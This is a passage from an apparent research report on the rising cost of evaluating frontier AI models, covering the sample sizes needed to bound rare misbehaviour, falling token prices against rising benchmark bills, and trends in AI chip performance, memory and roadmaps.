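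The table gives the cost at two prices per million tokens: $0.69, from the first section's hypothetical model on rented chips, and $2.94, the average across the eleven models in CLASHarness.

| Rate to rule out | Attempts with no case | Tokens | Cost at $0.69 | Cost at $2.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 billion | $2,100 | $8,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 billion | $21,000 | $88,000 |
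| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 billion | $210,000 | $880,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 trillion | $2.1 million | $8.8 million |

These are the best cases, in which the behaviour never appears. If it appears once, establishing the same bound requires about 4.7/p attempts, or 47,000 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. Measuring the rate requires more attempts than bounding it. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 observed cases, which at 1 in 10,000 would take a million attempts and 10 trillion tokens.

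Existing evaluations are far too small to rule out rare misbehavior. METR's roughly 1,000 attempts could rule out rates above about 1 in 330, and AutoformBench's 341 attempts per model could rule out rates above about 1 in 110. But a model that misbehaves once in 10,000 attempts would do so 100 times in a million uses, and popular models are used far more than that.

The bound also applies only to the situations tested. If an evaluator makes 300 attempts at each of 100 tasks, the result bounds the average rate on those 100 tasks but provides little evidence about other situations. Long attempts make the problem worse, because each one uses tokens that could have gone to many shorter ones. Later sections cover ways to learn about rare behaviour with fewer attempts.

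Measuring time horizons at high success rates is similarly difficult. METR doesn't report a time horizon at 99% success, partly because it would need many more very short tasks. A few broken tasks would also distort the result, because a 99% success rate allows only one failure per hundred tasks, and a single unfair failure would account for it.

### Why prices fall while bills rise

Evaluating the best AI models can become more expensive even as AI prices fall. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) finds that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rises by a factor of 3 to 18. Both can be true because they describe different models.

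The researchers, who work at MIT, took token prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis, a site that compares models. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, and the study uses the cheapest provider for each model. Multiplying them by the number of tokens that Epoch AI had recorded for each model gave the price of completing a benchmark once. They then fitted

log(benchmark price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

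where logit(score) is ln(score/(1 − score)). Because the equation includes the score, β₂ measures how the price changes over time for models that do equally well. The main results leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
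| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, the researchers attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. They allow a factor of only about 1.4 for hardware. The software estimate is weak because its interval includes the possibility of no fall.

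The second trend is the cost of running whichever model held the record at the time. The evidence for it is thinner, because the study's samples contain seven record-holders for the science questions and five for each of the other benchmarks. The 3-to-18 range is therefore a rough indication.

In the study's example of how the two trends combine, prices fall tenfold but the next improvement takes 100 times as much computation, so the new record costs ten times as much. The same calculation applies to the measured ranges. If last year's level of performance is now 5 times cheaper, and today's record-holder costs 3 times as much to run as last year's did, then today's record costs 15 times as much to run as last year's level of performance does today. At the top of both ranges, the ratio is 180.

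On AutoformBench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, proved 180 results, one fewer than Claude Fable 5, released in June. On the tasks that all nine models solved, Claude Fable 5 typically cost 8.6 times as much as the cheapest model, which was usually DeepSeek. So three months after Claude Fable 5 came out, someone could get similar performance for far less money. But testing DeepSeek would not have revealed the abilities of GPT-6 Astra, which was also released in September and proved 281 results.

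Evaluators mostly pay the price of the strongest models, because new dangerous capabilities are likely to appear in those models first. *Video2World* (2026) tested nine methods of turning videos into interactive simulations and spent an estimated $9,700 on model use. Two of the methods, which ran on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, accounted for about 63% of that total, at about $14 per attempt each.

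The MIT study may also understate the rise in costs for safety programmes, because it tracks benchmarks with fixed tasks and leaves out newer tests of agents. A small and uneven sample from 2026 suggests that costs rose on one of these newer tests, ARC-AGI-3. In a statement reposted under the title *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, ARC Prize estimated that retesting six earlier models would cost $40,000, or about $6,700 each. Testing Claude Opus 4.8 cost more than $10,000, and testing GPT-6 Astra a few months later cost at least $17,332.

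Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't grown as models have improved, even though evaluation bills have risen. The comparison matters for predicting when companies will use AI in place of workers, because a company saves a person's wages when the model succeeds. It doesn't help an evaluator's budget much, since an evaluation produces only a measurement.

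### What an expensive test shows about the future

Falling prices give safety programmes a reason to pay for expensive tests. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier points out that spending more on a model often reveals abilities that will soon be much cheaper to use. An expensive test today therefore gives warning of what many people will be able to do later. Without such tests, he argues, it may be hard to foresee large, imminent effects.

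The length of the warning depends on how fast prices fall. If a model can complete a dangerous task today for $10,000 and the price falls 5- to 10-fold a year, it will reach $100 in two to three years. Cottier gives a range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and at 900-fold the price would reach $100 in about eight months.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to counting the extra tokens that newer models use, which a price per token does not reflect, and to covering a later period with more models. Their estimate is probably the better guide to the cost of completing a whole task. Even so, the rate at which the cost falls varies greatly with the level of performance, from 1.7-fold a year for the lowest scores on the science questions to 31-fold for the highest. At 1.7-fold a year, a cost of $10,000 would take almost nine years to fall to $100.

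Evaluators can also use Cottier's argument to estimate how much to spend. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, a programme that wants a year's warning of a capability would need to give the model 5 to 10 times the budget it expects a user to have now. Two years' warning would take 25 to 100 times the user's budget. This extrapolation assumes that the capability will get cheaper about as fast as benchmark performance has.

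An expensive test gives weaker evidence when the model fails than when it succeeds. GPT-6 Astra failed on 63 of the Erdős problems despite the extra attempts, but it might have solved some of them with a slightly larger budget or a better scaffold.

Cottier estimated that thorough and timely evaluations might cost millions of dollars a year. Costs in 2026 make this estimate seem realistic, or even low. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 testing one model on one set of problems, and five tests of that size would cost more than $1 million.

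### Evaluation compared with training

One reply is that these sums hardly matter compared with the cost of building the models. Hugging Face notes that evaluation costs still look negligible for models that cost $50 million to $100 million to train. Running AutoformBench cost an average of about $14,000 per model, which is less than 0.03% of $50 million. All twelve of ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra together cost less than 1% of $50 million. If newer models cost more than that to train, the shares are even smaller.

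The reply is right for a developer running one benchmark, but it becomes less convincing as the tests become more thorough. Ruling out one behaviour at a rate of 1 in 10,000 costs about $880,000 at the CLASHarness price. If 50 behaviours each needed their own situations, the total would be $44 million, close to the lower training cost. A developer using the cheaper chips in the earlier example would pay about $10 million. It could also reduce the number of attempts by checking each one for several behaviours.

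Developers also test models during training. Pythia, a set of research models, came with 154 saved versions of each model. A test that costs $14,000 per run would cost about $2.2 million for that many versions. Hugging Face cites research suggesting that evaluation can cost more than training when researchers test all saved versions. In The Well, a collection of physics simulations, one training run takes 12 hours on an H100, and evaluating a new design takes 80 such runs. These examples involve small research models, so they don't show that evaluation costs more than training at the frontier.

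The costs of evaluation and training may also rise together. Gundlach and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, needs many attempts at increasingly complex tasks. If longer tasks make both evaluation and training more expensive, evaluation could remain a small share of a developer's costs even as spending on it grows.

None of this helps an outside evaluator, who has no training budget. Contributors to Inspect Evals, the public collection of tests that Abbas and colleagues maintain, often check new tests on a sample costing at most $100, or on 10–20% of the data. ARC Prize improved the instructions it gave to models but decided not to retest the six earlier models because of the estimated $40,000 cost. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* carries a note that it shows only systems costing less than $10,000 to run, a limit well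 below the lowest GPT-6 Astra bill.

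## How AI chips have improved compared with general computing

A fixed budget buys more evaluation each year as chips improve. In their study of AI prices, Gundlach and colleagues allowed for this with a factor of about 1.4 a year. The right factor depends on the chips measured and whether an evaluation needs fast arithmetic or fast memory.

### General computing since the 1960s

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. Transistors are the tiny switches that a chip combines to do arithmetic. In 1975 Moore revised the rate to every two years, which is now the usual statement of Moore's law. The law describes only the number of transistors, so it doesn't directly give a chip's speed or price.

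For about three decades, smaller transistors also made chips faster, for a reason that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × frequency

where capacitance is the charge the switch stores per volt, and frequency is how often it switches. If every dimension shrinks by 30%, capacitance and voltage also fall by 30%, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as often. Its power falls by half (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5), and so does its area. A chip of the same size can then hold twice as many transistors and run 40% faster without using more power. This pattern is Dennard scaling.

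By the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because too much current would leak through transistors that were supposed to be off. Without lower voltages, higher frequencies produced more heat, so frequencies rose much more slowly. Intel's fastest desktop processor ran at 3.8 billion cycles a second in 2004, and two decades later the fastest ran at about 6 billion. Manufacturers used the extra transistors in newer designs mostly to put several processors, or cores, on each chip, which only helps software that can divide its work between them. Benchmarks in John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* show processor performance growing by about 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, but only about 3.5% a year after 2015.

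Performance per dollar has a longer record. Epoch AI collected several estimates of its growth for a study of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that were first designed to draw images and that do many simple calculations at once. The research group AI Impacts found that the FLOP/s a dollar buys in general processors had grown tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, or about 35% a year. The economist William Nordhaus counted instructions instead of FLOP and found that performance per dollar doubled every 1.6 years, or grew 54% a year, in a period ending around 2000. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that the price of computing fell by a factor of hundreds of billions in the 60 years after 1940, which is about the rate Nordhaus found.

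GPUs kept improving faster than ordinary processors after Dennard scaling ended, because drawing an image divides easily into small calculations that can run at the same time. Running a neural network divides up just as easily, which is why AI researchers adopted GPUs. In Epoch AI's data on 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, FLOP/s per dollar grew about 33% a year, doubling every 2.46 years.

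### What a dollar of AI chips buys

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance every year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, after inflation. The 90% interval is 36% to 66%. At 49%, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, close to the pace Nordhaus found for general computing in the twentieth century.

The estimate covers 24 chips from six companies. For each quarter, Epoch AI calculated

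performance per dollar = Σ (performanceᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

where unitsᵢ is the number of chips of type i sold in that quarter. Performance is the chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 2×10¹⁵ on 8-bit numbers, and both come to about 1.6×10¹⁶. A chip therefore gets no credit for speed that it gains only by using shorter numbers. At Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000, the H100 delivers about 6.1×10¹¹ of these units per dollar. The average for all chips sold rose from 5.6×10¹¹ in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.4×10¹² in the last quarter of 2025.

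AI chips' performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year. Most of the growth came when buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, because a given chip's performance per dollar improves little after its launch. The H100's rose by only 25% in nearly three years, partly through price cuts and partly through inflation. Blackwell's GB200 and GB300 chips offered about 1.7 and 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar. Their share of spending rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to 47% in the first quarter of 2025 and 79% by the end of that year.

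Twelve quarters of data with one big change of chip generation can't firmly establish a long-run trend. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year instead of 49%. However, Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 has about 37 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's P100 from 2016, which is also about 49% a year over nine years. That comparison uses only two chips, but it suggests that the recent growth wasn't just a rebound from a slow period.

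Epoch AI used peak speeds from specification sheets, which are available for every chip and don't depend on the customer's model or software. Real speeds are lower, and software can raise them after the sale, which a measure based on peak speeds misses. Nvidia claims that software alone raised the throughput of its GB300 system on the model DeepSeek-R1 by 2.7 times in six months, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*.

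The prices are what each chip's first owner paid for it, excluding the rest of the server. Using purchase prices separates hardware progress from swings in the rental market, but it makes some chips look cheaper than they are for anyone else. Google's TPU v6e appears to offer 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI counts what Google pays its suppliers for the TPU and what Nvidia charges its customers for the GB300. Someone who rents a TPU also pays Google's margin.

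Evaluators who rent chips benefit from the 49% only if rents follow purchase prices. That wasn't happening in early 2026, when H100 rents were rising even though newer chips offered far more performance per dollar.

### Why older estimates are lower

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) compared 47 chips that AI researchers commonly used between 2010 and 2023 with 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021. The table gives doubling times, with yearly growth in brackets. Speed, price-performance and energy efficiency are measured for arithmetic on 32-bit numbers.

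| Measure | General GPUs | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2.3 years (35%) | 2.3 years (35%) |
| Price-performance | 2.5 years (32%) | 2.1 years (39%) |
| Energy efficiency | 2.7 years (29%) | 3.0 years (26%) |
| Memory capacity | 3.0 years (26%) | 4.0 years (19%) |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.6 years (21%) | 4.1 years (18%) |

On these measures, AI chips improved faster only in price-performance, and even that lead is doubtful. The interval for their doubling time runs from 1.6 to 2.9 years, which includes the figure for general GPUs. In its study of 470 GPUs, Epoch AI suggested that AI researchers had moved to better GPUs over time, which would make the hardware appear to improve faster than it did. It considered a doubling time of about 2.5 years more reliable.

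The older growth rate is lower than 49%, probably mainly because it is based on 32-bit arithmetic. Chip designers had shifted their effort to shorter numbers, and an H100 is about 15 times as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 32-bit ones. The older measure leaves out that gain. It can also rank chips in the wrong order. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming chip, had the best 32-bit price-performance in the 2023 data, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 did about ten times as many operations per dollar on 4-bit numbers.

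The older estimate also counts every chip model once, however few people bought it, while the newer one weights chips by spending and so rises quickly when buyers switch to a new generation. Only the newer estimate covers a period that includes Blackwell. But the statistical uncertainty is large enough that the trend may not have changed. The older interval corresponds to growth of 27% to 54% a year, which overlaps most of the newer interval of 36% to 66%.

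AI chips improved more slowly than general GPUs, most clearly in memory capacity, which doubled every 4.0 years on AI chips and every 3.0 years on general GPUs. The gap in energy efficiency growth is smaller and also depends on using 32-bit arithmetic. In the same data, AI chips were still more efficient on average than general GPUs. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) finds that the efficiency of the leading AI chips, using 16-bit arithmetic with matrix units, grew 40% a year, doubling every two years. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) puts the growth in 16-bit speed at 36% a year. Since frontier models run on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, the 40% figure is the better guide to the electricity an evaluation will use.

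### Where the gains come from

AI chips and ordinary processors both improve as transistors get smaller. In the 2023 data, the number of transistors on an AI chip grew 27% a year, doubling every 2.9 years, while clock speeds showed no significant change. This growth therefore accounts for most of the 35% yearly increase in 32-bit speed. The larger advantages of AI chips come from designing them for one kind of work.

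Using shorter numbers is the most important of these. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers needs much less space than one for 32-bit numbers, and each number takes a quarter of the memory. Eight bits can distinguish only 256 values, which is too few for a payroll program, but neural networks still work fairly well with the rounding. Epoch AI found that AI chips were on average 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, 13 times as fast with 8-bit numbers and 18 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as they were with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip. At the older rate of progress, an eightfold gain would have taken about seven years.

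Most of this gain can happen only once. A 4-bit number has 16 possible values, and halving its length twice more would leave a single bit. The speedups also seem to be shrinking, from an average of about 1.6 times when going from 16 bits to 8 to about 1.4 times when going from 8 to 4. Rounding can also make a model less accurate, so an evaluator who runs an open-weight model with shorter numbers than its users do may underestimate its abilities.

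The speedups also depend on matrix units, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers with a single instruction. This spreads the work of fetching and interpreting an instruction, which is much of what an ordinary core does, over many multiplications. Some scientific simulations can use matrix units, but web browsers and databases mostly follow links between pieces of data and compare values, which matrix units can't do. Adding matrix units was a one-time change, though designers can fit more on a chip as transistors shrink.

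General computing can adopt larger packages more easily. The machines that print chips can't make a single piece of silicon larger than 858 square millimetres, so Nvidia built Blackwell from two large pieces in one package. Server processors also combine several pieces. But more silicon costs more, so a larger package improves a chip's speed more than its price-performance. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch. Designers can keep adding silicon to a package until they reach limits on power, cooling or packaging.

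AI chips also have much faster links between them. Nvidia's links carry 900 GB a second to and from each H100, seven times as much as PCIe, the standard connection inside ordinary computers. Large models gain a lot from faster links because they have to be spread over many chips that exchange results at every step, while a website that handles each visitor separately gains little. Link speed has no obvious upper limit, unlike the gains from using shorter numbers.

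Some companies design their own AI chips, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. These chips leave out circuits that neural networks don't need, so they can't replace a general processor. They also let their owners avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin, which lowers costs once but doesn't make the chips improve any faster afterwards.

### Why long agent runs depend on memory

A chip's arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how fast a model can generate text. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters running on 20 H100s. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds, but reading all the parameters from memory takes 27 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

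Running many attempts together solves much of this problem, since they share each reading of the parameters, but it doesn't help with long transcripts. To relate a new token to the text before it, the chip has to read the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token. Attempts have different transcripts, so each needs its own cache.

Based on the sizes Epoch AI uses for the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, the cache takes up about 280 MB of memory at 8,000 tokens. At 262,000 tokens, it would take up about 9.2 GB. A rack of 72 GB200 chips has 13.4 TB of memory, enough for the model's 500 GB of parameters and about 1,400 of the longer caches. But the rack can read at most 576 TB a second, and Epoch AI's tests suggest that it achieves about 30% of that. With caches of that length, the rack can serve only about 480 attempts at once if each is to receive at least 35 tokens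 a second.

Speculative decoding can raise that number. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, so each reading of the cache can produce more than one token. According to Epoch AI, the best versions triple writing speed when bandwidth is the limit. In this example, that would raise the number of attempts to about 1,450, roughly as many as the rack's memory can hold. Running more would require more memory as well as more bandwidth.

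Agents make such long caches common. Artificial Analysis reports that results from tools typically make an agent's transcript grow quickly, while the model's own outputs are often only a few hundred tokens. SemiAnalysis notes that when the caches no longer fit next to the chip, operators can move some of them to the server's ordinary memory or to storage drives. Both are slower, so the system has to move the data back efficiently.

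Memory on AI chips has grown faster since the 2023 study. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* puts the increase in bandwidth at two to three times per generation. But latency, the delay before requested data begin to arrive, hasn't improved. A rack's total token output can therefore grow faster than the speed of any single attempt, which matters when an evaluator has only a few days with a model.

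The price of bandwidth has also fallen more slowly than the price of arithmetic. Epoch AI's figures imply that a GB300 costs about 1.6 times as much as an H100 did in 2025, and it has 2.4 times the bandwidth and 3.6 times the memory. From the H100 to the GB300, performance per dollar rose 2.3-fold on Epoch AI's arithmetic measure, but bandwidth per dollar rose only about 1.5-fold.

That comparison still understates what the newer chips can do, because a model's parameters have to fit in memory before it can run. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total. After loading the 500 GB of Kimi K2.6's parameters, they have room for 15 of the 9.2 GB caches, or about two per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s also needs only one copy of the parameters, which leaves room for about 2,200 caches, or 31 per chip. Each GB300 has 3.6 times the memory of an H100 but can hold about 16 times as many attempts, if memory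 is the only limit.

Measurements show the same effect on a smaller scale. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares the two Blackwell systems running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The GB300 costs 20% more per hour. Based on the GB300's specifications, SemiAnalysis expected at most 1.25 times the GB200's performance per dollar, but it measured up to 2.31 times. It attributes the difference to the GB300's larger memory, which lets the rack divide the model among its chips in a way that doesn't fit on the GB200. The 2.31 figure is the best result across different settings, so an evaluator shouldn't expect it in all of them.

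### The Inference Performance Index

Neither arithmetic speed nor bandwidth alone predicts how many agents a chip can serve, so Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index in November 2026. The index combines arithmetic speed at different precisions, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and the links between chips to estimate how many requests a chip can handle at once in a typical agent workload. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

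The Russian technology site ixbt.com describes the method in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Each request in the model workload has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. Epoch AI applied the index to all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 and up to the second quarter of 2026, and estimated that agent capacity grew by a factor of 4.6, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1. The 2.6 figure refers to peak speed on 8-bit numbers.

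Both figures include growth in the number of chips, so neither is a rate of technical progress. Dividing one by the other better shows how the hardware changed. For the same amount of 8-bit computing, the world's chips could serve about 1.8 times as many agent requests as a year earlier, mostly because of Blackwell chips. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips accounted for about 73% of agent capacity but only 50% of peak computing. In Epoch AI's model, a GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

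The results depend on the workload. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips was growing 4.1-fold a year and their computing capacity 3.4-fold. It estimated that output would also grow 3.4-fold a year, for both short and long inputs. That calculation assumed that the model processes each request's input from the beginning, which takes a lot of arithmetic. The November index assumes that the long context is already in the cache, so memory matters more. This is closer to how agents work when the serving system stores their transcripts. For an evaluation of separate questions, the May figure is probably the better guide.

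The index is also calculated from specifications and doesn't account for software quality. When Epoch AI checked it against the model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput. An error that affected all chips equally wouldn't change the growth rate, but software for older chips has had more time to mature, so the index may exaggerate Blackwell's advantage.

Total agent capacity is unlikely to keep growing 4.6-fold a year. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and Epoch AI regards the move to Blackwell as an unusually large step.

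In a post about AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions, Nvidia claims an even larger gain, with up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt on a GB300 system as on the H200. This should be harder to achieve than the same gain per chip, since a GB300 draws more power than an H200. But the claim covers only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at one required speed, and the requests average only about 27,000 tokens. The model's size may explain much of the gap, because its parameters would leave little memory for agents on a small group of H200s. Nvidia also has an incentive to publish its best case, so the eightfold estimate seems a safer basis for planning.

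### Ordinary processors and the price of memory

Agents still depend on general processors. An agent's tools are functions that read files, query databases or run tests, and they run mostly on these processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Our first step at defining a CPU benchmark for agentic AI*. AA-AgentPerf simulates tool calls with a median delay of one second. If every call took that long, an attempt that made 1,000 calls one after another would spend about 17 minutes on them, however fast the AI chips were. If tools take up a fifth of an attempt's time, doubling the model's speed shortens the attempt by only 40%, and even an infinitely fast model would shorten it by only 80%.

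Demand for AI chips has also affected the price of ordinary computers, because both need memory from the same few manufacturers. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked layers of the memory found in any computer. Micron, one of the three main producers, has said that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon as standard memory for the same number of bits. When producers make more of it, they have less factory capacity left to make memory for laptops, phones and servers.

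In December 2025, Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory brand, to supply larger customers. The same month, Raspberry Pi, which makes small, cheap computers, raised the price of its 16 GB model from $120 to $145. It blamed the cost of memory, which it linked to the building of AI data centres. The price of a typical PC should rise by a smaller percentage, since memory is a smaller part of its cost. If memory makes up 15% of a computer's price and becomes twice as expensive, the computer costs 15% more. Processors now improve so slowly that this increase can cancel several years of progress in how much general computing a dollar buys.

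## How much further chips can improve by 2036

Chip companies have published plans up to 2029, so an estimate for 2036 has to cover about seven years with no announced products. The estimate depends on how much further each source of improvement can go.

### What companies have announced and shipped

Nvidia designs its chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. In the table below, N2, A14, A13 and A12 are TSMC's manufacturing processes, and the rest are Nvidia chips. The Nvidia figures come from The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs*. The TSMC figures come from Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*.

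| Product | Planned date | Announced features | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | late 2025 | 2-nanometre process | in production |
| Rubin | late 2026 | 5×10¹⁶ FLOP/s (4-bit), 288 GB of memory | shipping |
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (4-bit), 1 TB of memory | announced, design in doubt |
| Feynman | 2028 | stacked chips, custom memory | announced |
| A14 | 2028 | about 25% denser than N2 | announced, trial production in 2027 |
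| A13 and A12 | 2029 | A13 needs 6% less area than A14 | announced |

Rubin brought Nvidia nearly $20 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, and Observer reports that Google, Microsoft and Oracle already run it in their data centres.

The plan for 2027 is less certain. Rubin Ultra was to have four large pieces of silicon in one package, but SemiAnalysis reported in June that Nvidia had cancelled that version. *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) describes a simpler replacement. In July, SemiAnalysis said that Kyber, the rack meant to hold 144 Rubin Ultra chips, would slip by more than a year to 2028. SemiAnalysis blamed a circuit board inside the rack that is hard to manufacture, according to *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (The News International). Nvidia replied that its roadmap hadn't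 changed (TechNews, *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認*, 2026), and Colette Kress repeated in November that it was on track (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Nvidia has an interest in denying delays, so the announced speed of Rubin Ultra seems too doubtful to plan on.

Google doesn't seem to have published a comparable roadmap for its TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. The total computing capacity shipped doubled, so the average TPU was about 21% more powerful.

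### Smaller transistors

Transistors are shrinking more slowly than TSMC's process names imply. If the names were real lengths, going from N2 (2 nanometres) to A14 (1.4 nanometres) would double the number of transistors in a given area. In July 2026, TSMC promised an increase of nearly 20%, according to *TSMC A14 Chips Mass Production by 2028* (2026), and on a slide from November it promised about 25%. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an industry roadmap that also projects slow shrinkage. The distance from one transistor to the next is about 48 nanometres in a "3-nanometre" process, and the roadmap projects that it will fall only to 38 nanometres by 2037.

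If TSMC kept increasing transistor density by 20–25% every three years, density would roughly double in ten years. Moore's law would have given a 32-fold increase. Even a doubling would make computing cheaper only if the price of a finished silicon wafer less than doubled.

Energy efficiency has more room to improve. TSMC expects the circuits in high-performance chips to be 2.3 times as energy-efficient on its A12 process as on N3P, the 3-nanometre process it introduced about five years earlier. That is an improvement of about 18% a year, which already includes gains from better circuit design as well as better transistors.

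A new kind of transistor would have to be well into development by about 2030 to matter in 2036. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, says that developing a new process, building the factories and reaching large-scale production now takes five to seven years, according to TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (2026).

Chips could still improve through the use of High-NA EUV machines, which can print finer patterns. DonanımHaber's *TSMC, 2029'a kadarki yol haritasını açıkladı* reports that TSMC is putting them off because they are very expensive and its current machines still have room for improvement. High-NA EUV machines also halve the largest piece of silicon that a factory can print, from 858 to 429 square millimetres, so designers who use them will need to join more pieces together.

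### Larger packages and stacked chips

Joining pieces side by side is already difficult. Hardwareluxx's *Probleme beim Packaging* suggests that Nvidia gave up the four-piece Rubin Ultra because the package warps during manufacturing. A bend of a few thousandths of a millimetre can stop a piece from touching all of its connections, and larger packages bend more. The industry is working on glass bases that would stay flatter.

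Stacking chips keeps the package small and shortens the wires between them. Nvidia plans to do this with Feynman in 2028 but hasn't said what it will stack. Putting a layer of memory under the arithmetic units is easier than adding a second layer of arithmetic units, because memory gives off little heat. Two layers of arithmetic units would produce about twice as much heat in the same area, and heat from the lower layer would have to pass through the upper one. TSMC plans to stack one A14 chip on another from 2029.

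Neither method makes silicon cheaper. A stack of two chips uses as much silicon as two separate chips and adds a manufacturing step that can fail. Stacking helps because data travels shorter distances, so it should improve energy efficiency and usable speed more than peak performance per dollar.

### Shorter numbers

The H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and Rubin does 5×10¹⁶ on 4-bit numbers. If speed doubles whenever the length of the numbers halves, shorter numbers account for a factor of 4 in this 50-fold gain. Using two pieces of silicon instead of one accounts for another factor of 2. That leaves a factor of about 6 for smaller transistors, better design and higher power.

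Headline figures for chip progress often mix speeds measured at different numerical precisions. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang, holds that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) criticizes this figure for mixing 16-bit with 4-bit speeds, and finds a rate of progress only about half as high.

Shorter numbers save so much work because the work of multiplying grows with the square of their length. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about 16 times as many small steps as multiplying two 4-bit numbers. Going from 4 bits to 2 would cut the multiplier's work by another factor of 4, but each number could then take only four possible values.

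The memory savings are also shrinking. In Nvidia's 4-bit format, every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, which brings the true size to 4.5 bits per number. A 2-bit version with the same scale factor would take 2.5 bits per number, so it would cut memory use by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2. Halving the number of bits once more might work for some models, but this source of progress will probably run out well before 2036.

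### Memory

Rubin has 3.3 times the 4-bit speed of the B300, the Blackwell chip before it, but the same 288 GB of memory. Nvidia planned to raise memory to 1 TB with Rubin Ultra, mostly by doubling the number of memory stacks.

Moving data takes far more energy than doing arithmetic on it. According to figures Ho and colleagues collected, reading one bit from a chip's main memory takes about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15. Fetching a single 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as about 530 operations. Reading the 9.2 GB cache of a long agent transcript once would take about 0.37 joules. An H100 could do 5×10¹¹ operations with that energy, more than twice as many as the first section's hypothetical model needs for a token.

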